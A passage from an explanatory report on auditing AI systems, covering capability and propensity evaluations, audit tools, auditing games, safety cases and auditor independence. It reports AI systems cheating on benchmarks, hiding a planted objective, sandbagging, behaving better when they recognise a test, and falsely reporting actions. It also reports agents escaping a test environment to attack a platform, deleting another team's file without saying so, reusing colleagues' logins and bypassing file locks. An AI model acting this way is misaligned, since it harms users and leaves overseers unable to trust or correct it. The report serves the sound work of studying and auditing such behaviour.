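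In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With only ten test attempts, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

An evaluation also needs a threshold, set in advance, at which the result would change a decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets needs strong safeguards before release. Completing AISI's simulated network would justify a harder test, but it would not show that a model has reached this threshold, because the network had no defenders watching for intruders. Failing all ten attempts would not show that a model is below the threshold either, because that result is consistent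 with a success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

Cheating can make capability scores too high. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% after excluding passes obtained by cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15% of all runs. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. People confirmed each case, but NIST warned that its software might have missed others. Because NIST also studied different runs, comparing the two figures can't show how much of the difference comes from missed cases.

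The tools an evaluator provides can also create risks outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

### Automated behavioural audits

Building realistic situations by hand and reading the results takes researchers a long time. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that leaves most of this work to models. An audit has four steps:

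1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to test.
2. An auditor model invents the details and talks to the target, the model under test. It plays the user and also makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other behaviour.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

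For the hospital's assistant, the seed might be "The archive of old scans stops responding. See whether the assistant admits that it could not compare the scans." The auditor, posing as a radiologist, asks for a report that compares today's scan with last year's. When the assistant requests the old scan, the auditor returns an error message. If the report then says "no change since last year", the judge can score it as deceptive, because the transcript shows that the assistant never saw the old scan.

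Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding more to the pattern of the story than to any harm. A high score for whistleblowing may therefore partly reflect how the scenario was written.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed and three judges scored every transcript, which gave each target 1,086 scores. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their size depends on how many seeds offer a chance to misbehave. If only 18 of the 181 seeds gave a model reason to lie, a model that lied in all 18 would average about 0.1 out of 1.

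Bloom, a companion tool, measures one chosen behaviour by generating many scenarios and reporting the share in which the judge scores that behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested Bloom on ten models, each instructed to show a particular quirk, and on the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the quirk was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

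The choice of auditor also affects the results. One quirk made a model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the scores for the quirky and ordinary models differed by about one point, compared with about six for other auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that results can depend on the context the auditor receives. In that study, the auditor GPT-5.6 refused to run some tests of harmful requests. An audit report should therefore name the auditor and the judge, and include the seeds.

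The third version of Petri incorporates Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as independent of any AI company.

### How well judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. A correlation of 1 means the judge and the people ranked the transcripts in the same order. The team had refined its instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

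Rank correlation does not detect a judge that scores consistently too high or too low. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them, but would push many more transcripts over Bloom's threshold of 7. The team therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two extremes.

How well AI judges agree with human raters depends on the behaviour being scored. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the two on 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Averaging the scores for each model improved agreement on most traits, but agreement on deference stayed poor. A hospital worried about an assistant that gives in to senior doctors should make sure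 the judge has been checked for that behaviour before relying on it.

Judges also do better when they score one quality at a time. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts. The judge that scored qualities separately matched the labels better than Petri's default, which scores them all together.

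Blatant cheating is easy to identify, but cheating in long records is much harder to judge. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Meta's HackBench has 169 records of AI agents doing research, averaging 264 commands each, and typically only one command in a record is a cheat. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, according to a Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*.

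A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate of cheating most when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. A model that cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs would get about 29 flags, 20 of them wrong, which is nearly three times the true number. A model that cheats in 600 of 1,000 runs would get about 548 flags, which is only about 9% too few.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds ways to cheat into its tasks so that software can detect their use automatically, without a judge. An auditor would still need a judge to detect any cheats that the designers didn't build in.

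### Auditing games

An audit can miss a fault that no scenario triggered, even if the judge agrees with human reviewers about every transcript. Auditing games measure how well audits find faults. One team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained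 it not to reveal this aim, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it.

Later studies used different auditors or planted different faults. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the same model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues at AISI planted sandbagging, a tendency to underperform on capability tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

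| Game | Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three teams | Weights and training data | All three found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues | One team | Outputs only | Did not find it |
| Bricken and colleagues | AI agent | Conversation, data analysis and internal signals | Found it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the agent pooled many investigations |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team, five models | Outputs, internal signals and further training | Could not reliably tell which models were underperforming |
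| *AuditBench* | AI agent, 56 models | Different tools in different runs | Did best with tools that used only outputs |

The first game weakly supports Casper and colleagues' argument that access to outputs alone is not enough. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the one team with less access may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams could find the invented documents in the training data, but a model that developed a bad objective by accident would probably have no training documents describing that objective.

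*AuditBench* seems to show the opposite, but it tested what an AI agent could do with each tool. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but didn't help the agent, which may have had difficulty using that evidence. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended on how the researchers had planted it, so the success rate in one auditing game is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

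In the game run by Marks and colleagues, every team examined the same faulty model, so the game could not measure false alarms. Tests of backdoor detectors usually include clean models for this reason. Taylor and colleagues also included normal models, and found that a little further training on correct answers consistently brought out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities but sometimes improved normal models too. An auditor who took any improvement as a sign of sandbagging would therefore wrongly flag some normal models.

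### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
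|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each score is the average of the rates in the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes them as shares of scenarios, but 62.8% of 25 is not a whole number. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them, so a buyer should look at the separate results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes.

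With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its ranking relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. The gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to come from chance alone.

The comparison also depends on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three coding models in three situations, and a different model did worst in each. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login details, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get round a lock on a file, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to change things when the user had only asked a question. If a tracker tested only one of these situations, its choice would determine which model ranked worst. On one early set of tasks, the evaluator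 METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to cheat about 80% of the time, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

The wording of instructions also has a large effect on cheating. Kouremetis found that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter, although four models cheated more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that he was testing "your ability to play chess", and it used a chess program in all 20 games. When he added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though five games is a small sample.

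Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have treated the program as part of its ability. This is a fair objection to calling the first result cheating, but the model did not disclose that it had used the program in any of the 20 games. An auditor should score the use of the program and the failure to disclose it separately. UK AISI reduces the ambiguity by counting an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's stated scope or breaks an explicit rule.

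A follow-up test can show whether a model misunderstood a limit or ignored it. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing file locks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra completely stopped bypassing them, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each scenario is fair. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

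### When models recognise a test

The most serious objection to all propensity tests is that a model may recognise them and behave better than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use with a ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to do well on published behaviour tests.

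One of the two main ways researchers measure whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions that it might be in one. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models did so 17–21% of the time. This is a minimum rate of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The other measure is the realism win rate. A model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick the more realistic. If it can't tell them apart, it should pick the audit about 50% of the time. The measure probably overstates how often models recognise tests, because it prompts them to look for a difference. Menon, who studied the measure during a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, also found that the model's choice can depend on which transcript comes first.

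Several methods now exist to make audits more realistic. Researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from working systems. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message, then had a copy of the target criticise them and choose the most natural. They also tested Dish, an add-on for Petri that runs the target inside the software that developers use in practice. Lim and Neo cut off real coding sessions partway and let the auditor continue from there.

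| Method | Model | Realism win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real instructions, tools and code | Average of several | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Drafting and criticism | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Drafting and criticism | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Dish | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Dish | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Continuing real sessions | Average of three | 29% | 42% |

The studies used different judges and transcripts, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. The last result looks the best, since the untouched sessions scored 43%, but it may overstate how well the method works. Part of every transcript was a real session, and the judge may have been responding mostly to that part. In 900 of these audits, the models themselves never stated that they were in a test, and they wondered about it in five.

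*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural messages alone did not make whole audits harder to spot, probably because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations were oddly structured. Some of these signs are unavoidable. For example, a test of whether the assistant hides a mistake has to include a mistake.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

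A model that recognises a test is a problem for an auditor only if it then behaves differently. In the fellowship study, the large gain in realism did not significantly change how often models cheated. Anthropic's changes for Petri 2.0 cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47%, and most models misbehaved about as often as before. Both results are mildly reassuring, but even the more realistic audits in the fellowship study won only a third of their comparisons, so the models may still have recognised many of them as tests.

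Ahlqvist and colleagues found that as the audits became more realistic, worrying behaviour rose in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell in GPT-5.5. The change in the scenarios partly explains the fall in GPT-5.5. The original audits often presented it with blatant wrongdoing and nobody to tell, and it would take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions gave it someone to contact, so it raised the matter inside the organisation.

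Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but complied with more of them when they came up gradually in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed. Hospital work is also long and routine, so these results are more relevant to the assistant than its response to a dramatic request.

Realistic test scenarios can also hide a model's tendency to misbehave. Petri 2.0's scenarios placed the chance to misbehave later and among more ordinary material, and some models missed it. An auditor should check that the model noticed the chance before counting a run as good behaviour.

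With access to the weights, an auditor can also look for signs in the model's internal activity that it recognises tests. The auditor compares this activity when the model processes tests and real use, finds a pattern that distinguishes the two, and suppresses that pattern while the model works. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour became more common in some cases. Suppressing a pattern can also disrupt the model in other ways, so the auditor needs to compare the result with what happens when unrelated patterns are suppressed.

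In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested the approach on a model they had trained to add a harmless kind of note to its code only when it believed it was in a test. Adjusting the model's internal signals made it behave as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. They could confirm the result because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, whereas nobody knows in advance what the hospital's assistant would do differently when unobserved.

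## Turning test results into an independent audit

The checks described so far would leave the hospital's auditor with separate findings: the classifier flags 93% of collapsed lungs, a search for backdoors found nothing, and the report-writing assistant usually notes when it can't open an old scan. But the hospital wants to know whether patients will be safe once it switches the whole system on. To answer that, the auditor has to combine the findings into an argument. The hospital also needs a good reason to trust the auditor.

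### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, which Davis and colleagues describe as a common approach to auditing.

The hospital's claim might be that, for at least 85% of adults with a collapsed lung, the system will flag the scan and a radiologist will open it within 30 minutes. Suppose the vendor has dealt with the portable machines by giving their scans a lower threshold than scans from fixed machines. The auditor splits the claim into steps and looks for evidence of each:

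| Step | Evidence (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the collapsed lung | Past scans from both types of machine, which two radiologists also read | 93% |
| The hospital's software displays the flag | Software logs from a one-month trial | 98% |
| A radiologist opens the scan within 30 minutes | The same logs | 95% |

A patient benefits only if every step works, so the auditor multiplies the results: 0.93 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.87. The claim holds only narrowly, although each result looks comfortable by itself. The last two figures cover all flagged scans, including false alarms, so the argument assumes that the software and the radiologists handle real collapsed lungs as well as they handle flagged scans overall.

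Writing out the argument also exposes gaps. This argument depends on the installed software using the same thresholds as the auditor's test, but nothing in the table shows that it does.

### A sound model in a badly integrated system

Suppose the installer entered the two thresholds the wrong way round:

| Machine | Collapsed lungs | Flagged, correct thresholds | Flagged, swapped thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
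| Fixed | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Portable | 40 | 37 | 24 |
| Both | 100 | 93 | 82 |

The classifier has not changed, and an auditor who tested it separately would get 93% again. Staff might not notice the fault either, because extra false alarms from the fixed machines could offset the missing flags from the portable ones. But the chain now gives 0.82 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.76, well below the required 85%.

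A small end-to-end test would find the fault. The auditor could send 20 images from portable machines, all known to show collapsed lungs, through the installed system. With the thresholds swapped, the system would flag about 12, with less than a 1% chance of flagging 18 or more.

A similar mistake went undetected for years in OxRec, an algorithm the Dutch probation service used to estimate whether people would reoffend. The formulas for convicted people and for suspects had been swapped since 2018, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) calculated that this made the risk assessment wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. The service, which used OxRec in about 44,000 cases a year, has stopped using it.

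Besides being installed badly, OxRec relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling, yet the swap still lasted until the inspection. A reviewer can examine a formula's inputs closely without checking which people the service applies it to.

Auditors can find such faults by mapping the system before they test it. *Auditing AI systems in practice* describes a checklist, developed under a European Data Protection Board programme, in which auditors map how an algorithm interacts with other technical systems and with people's decisions. At the hospital, auditors would then test each connection on the map, such as those from scanner to classifier and from classifier to display.

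The auditor should reach a conclusion on each claim in the safety case. For example, the auditor might conclude that the evidence supports the 85% claim for adults with the software settings checked on 3 March, that it does not support any claim about children, and that a search found no backdoor but could have missed one.

### What system-integration audits omit

Davis and colleagues call such checks system-integration audits. Their August 2026 review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They identify two integration failures as primary contributors. Boeing updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots were not trained to counter its errors.

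The review sorts audits by the connection they examine:

| Connection | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Between parts of one AI system | Does the display software read the classifier's score correctly? |
| Between a system and the people or place around it | Do radiologists act on the flags, or have false alarms taught them not to? |
| Between two AI systems | What happens to the assistant if another company changes the language model underneath it? |

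The last connection, between a general-purpose model and the products built on it, was the least well covered. Audits usually assessed one or the other, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault between them. But products depend heavily on the models they use. For example, tests of Claude's answers would not have predicted that Belo, an Argentine financial company, would lose its access to Anthropic's model without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts.

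Established audits in aerospace have independent outside auditors and follow a recognised standard. Most of the 58 documents in the review did neither:

| Feature | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Took an internal approach to auditing | Nearly 75% |
| Proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one | 65.5% |
| Used the term "auditor" | 44.8% |
| Assessed compatibility (whether connected parts work together) | 10.3% |
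| Assessed completeness (whether a process has all the parts it needs) | 8.6% |
| Assessed oversight (who has the authority to overrule or stop the system) | 6.9% |
| Referred to an established standard or certification | Under 5% |

Some of the documents contained claims that went beyond what was tested. One was presented as an audit of systems that classify skin cancers, but its tests measured only the models' performance. The researchers searched in November 2024 and left out formal standards, so they will have missed recent progress. But they kept only documents that treated integration as central, so AI audits in general probably check it even less.

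### The audit offices' catalogue

Public audit offices check government bodies on behalf of parliaments, and some have turned their methods for AI into a reusable procedure. The UK's National Audit Office produced an AI auditing catalogue with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. It covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and monitoring in live use. For each of these, it identifies risks specific to AI and turns them into a checklist. A helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect and makes evidence easier to collect.

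Norway's audit office has published the questions and scoring it used with an earlier catalogue, which five of the six countries wrote in 2020. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* groups questions under principles such as privacy, equal treatment and robustness. Auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, which earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and report the total for each principle as a percentage. With five of the robustness questions, reworded here, the hospital's result might be:

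| Question | Invented finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone monitor the model's output? | Staff count the flags but don't compare them with final diagnoses | 0.5 |
| How does the system respond to faulty or manipulated data? | Nobody has tested this | 0 |
| What controls apply to changes in the code or model? | Two people approve every change | 1 |
| Did the developer keep training and test data separate? | Yes, with records | 1 |
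| Did the developer compare the model with alternatives? | With one older product | 0.5 |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Riksrevisjonen calls this an "activity level" because a low or medium rating may be enough for some systems, so 60% is neither a pass nor a fail. Good record-keeping can also offset a lack of testing in the percentage. The hospital gets the full score for its change controls even if both approvers overlooked the swapped thresholds. An auditor can use a checklist to establish that a control exists, but has to run a test to find out whether it works.

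Riksrevisjonen applied its questions to four systems, including one for medical diagnosis. It decided not to assess security by design separately, partly because it judged that none of the four faced AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. For the medical system, it treated AI-specific security as part of monitoring performance, which is a weak substitute because a backdoor does not show up in ordinary performance figures.

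Auditors disagree somewhat about how much technical skill this work takes. Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, argues that highly specialised knowledge is not always necessary, because simple questions, such as who will maintain the model once the consultants leave, can reveal a lot. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* expects auditors to understand common programming languages and cloud services. The skill needed depends on the task, since an auditor must be able to program to reproduce a model's results but not to ask whether a maintenance plan exists.

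The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported faults including poor control over an algorithm's performance, bias and unauthorised access. The responsible minister promised to work on them with the agencies.

### In-Q-Tel's three audits

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, took a more hostile approach. Its auditors began by assuming that each tool had serious faults and could cause harm, according to Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*. Between June 2021 and January 2023, they examined three tools for ethics, bias, security and user experience.

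FakeFinder, which detects deepfakes, combined models that had done best in a competition with more than 35,000 entries. One of these models was over six times as likely to wrongly flag a video if it showed an East Asian face rather than a White one. The auditors also found that every labelled deepfake in the competition's training data was a face swap. Many of the models had therefore learned to detect face swaps and missed other kinds of fake, which users would not know from the label "deepfake detector".

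The auditors imagined an analyst using RoBERTa, a language model, to find names of people and organisations in documents. This gave them a way to judge errors, because a missed name could spoil an intelligence assessment. The most striking security fault was in Jupyter, a common program for working with models, rather than in RoBERTa itself. It let the team view or change files that should have been hidden.

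SkyScan photographs and labels aircraft. Two auditors, one of them a hardware expert, fed it false GPS signals. A team of only data scientists might not have thought of this attack.

All three audits found important faults that the model's accuracy score does not capture. However, auditors who look for harm will nearly always find some, so they also have to report how much each fault matters for the intended use. Their choice of use case therefore affects the verdict, and a different use of RoBERTa would need a new assessment.

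### Letting affected people choose the criteria

A project called PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) lets people without a background in AI set the criteria. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes four stages:

1. The organisation that starts the audit describes the system in plain language.
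2. It invites people who use the system or whom its decisions affect.
3. Each participant identifies possible benefits and harms, chooses ways to measure them, and gives the system a pass or a fail.
4. The organisation collects the results and draws up a plan of action.

At the hospital, a radiologist might fail the classifier if it raised more than ten false alarms a shift. A patient who can't stand for an X-ray might fail it if it missed more collapsed lungs on portable machines than on fixed ones. The vendor's overall detection rate measures neither. The two criteria can conflict, since lowering the threshold for portable machines would catch more collapsed lungs but also raise more false alarms. PHAWM makes that disagreement visible, but the hospital would still have to settle it.

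The organisation being audited may also choose the participants and decide what to do with their verdicts, so the method broadens the criteria without making the audit independent.

### Who selects, pays and admits the auditor

A vendor that commissions the audit of its own classifier can choose a firm known for leniency, decide whether to hire that firm again, and withhold the training data that would reveal the worst faults. This can distort the result even if the auditor is honest.

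Selection alone can have a large effect. If each competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, and the vendor privately hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. A reader who saw only the published report could not know about the other two.

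The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Public companies, by contrast, have their accounts checked by outside auditors accredited by an independent board.

There is a case for keeping some audits inside the company. *Independent Evaluations*, by the US government agency NTIA, accepts that forcing firms to open up may make their self-examination less rigorous, because staff may be less frank if outsiders will read their notes. But it also warns that people may be more forgiving when they evaluate their own work, and considers independence crucial for public trust. *Pragmatic Auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adds that internal audits encourage developers to document their data and models. Outside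 auditors need those documents too, so the two kinds of audit work best together.

### Remedies compared

Reformers have proposed several remedies, which address different parts of the conflict:

| Remedy | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Developer, from approved firms | Developer | Developer |
| Professional standards | Developer | Developer | Developer |
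| Legal access rights | Developer, unless the law specifies otherwise | Developer, unless the law specifies otherwise | The law |
| Pooled fund | Depends on the fund's rules | The fund | Developer |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Industry, through fees | Developer, unless the law specifies otherwise |

Singapore's scheme, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation*, assesses companies that test generative AI applications and introduces accredited ones to possible customers. Accreditation should exclude incompetent testers, but competent ones still have a reason to please whoever is paying them.

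Professional standards make a lenient report easier to spot. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, an auditor's criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits, points out that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair". The hospital's auditor could instead audit the claim that the classifier flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs in both men and women, and a second auditor could check the result.

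Legal access rights, when enforced, stop a developer from hiding its most damaging evidence. Davis and colleagues cite an international audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems under audit. They also note that weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law makes access difficult to obtain in practice.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund, run by an independent nonprofit, so that developers don't pay their auditors directly. Assessors would need good security and a track record in adversarial testing, and would use methods from an approved list that could be updated as the technology changes.

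The Federation of American Scientists' proposal goes furthest, with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. In the example above, a vendor with one assigned auditor would have a 20% chance of a wrongly clean report instead of 49%. The proposal's four main recommendations don't include access rights, so a developer might still decide what the assigned auditor sees.

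The fees would also be opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. The Federation of American Scientists would rely on private auditors because, it warns, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That is also a reason to worry about a federal body that decides who audits whom.

In a rival model, licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet government safety standards. Companies would opt in to gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which supports the idea. Competition could lower prices, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if developers choose who verifies them. A draft US bill would avoid some of this risk by requiring audits twice a year from state-licensed auditors with no direct business relationship with the developer,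 according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*. The draft does not specify which developers it would cover.

### What current laws require

Illinois's new law has the clearest requirement, which is that frontier developers undergo independent audits every year. California's registry of auditors does not by itself require developers to hire anyone on it. The AI companies' December agreement with the White House is voluntary, and so is signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

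The Federation of American Scientists also lists the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as laws that help make evaluation central to governing frontier AI. A law that requires a model to be evaluated may not require an outsider to do it, so anyone relying on a legally required evaluation should check who carried it out and who chose the evaluator.

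### Cost, secrecy, expertise and premature standards

Outside audits are expensive, and a fixed cost burdens small vendors most. One answer is to require audits only for higher-risk uses, where Benbouzid and colleagues note that people consider them especially useful. But someone has to decide which uses are high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) examined 70 public organisations with 433 AI systems and found that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Private vendors that would have to pay for an audit have at least as strong an incentive, so an outsider should check the classification as well.

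Developers also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or model weights. The risk is real, but Davis and colleagues point out that other industries also have intellectual property and still allow audits. A confidentiality agreement can protect the vendor's code without letting the vendor veto the published conclusion.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* cites a "substantial gap" between the demand for people who can put responsible AI into practice and the supply, and calls for more investment in training. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026), in *The state of artificial intelligence*, also list limited technical expertise among the main challenges for public audit institutions, although their study covers those institutions' own use of AI, not their audits of AI systems. Strict accreditation could make the shortage worse at first by excluding some of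 the few people who can do the work.

The strongest objection to detailed rules is that nobody yet agrees on what an AI audit is. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that laws use "audit" for anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. The documents in the August 2026 review contained more than 28 approaches, which together assessed 33 qualities. If governments set a standard now, auditors might check whatever is easiest to document, and developers could advertise a clean report that means little.

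Rules that prescribe particular tests go out of date when someone invents a better one. This is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a weak one against requiring audits at all. A law could let auditors choose their tests but require them to publish their claims, their evidence, what access they had and who funded them, so that readers could judge each audit.

### The UK's diagnosis of its audit market

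The UK government's September 2025 roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the projection is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

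The headline figures give little information about independent audits. According to the roadmap, third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of the market and face numerous barriers. A large assurance market could therefore still have few independent auditors for a hospital to hire.

In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, a professional body for IT (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label does not show whether the present government has kept or withdrawn the policy, and it is unclear which of the roadmap's plans will survive.

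## How public funding decides which audit tools are built

Government research agencies have paid for many of the tools available to auditors. An agency usually starts by publishing a call for proposals, which describes a problem and invites researchers to apply for money to work on it. The call also specifies who may apply, what access to the AI system they should assume, what they must deliver and when the funding ends. Any of these terms can influence which kind of tool researchers build.

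### The buyer in TrojAI's call

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, created TrojAI to find backdoors. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the programme's call for proposals, assumes a buyer who has just received a finished model, like "a customer who has commissioned or purchased an AI". The buyer can inspect the weights and source code and may have some clean examples to run, but does not have the training data.

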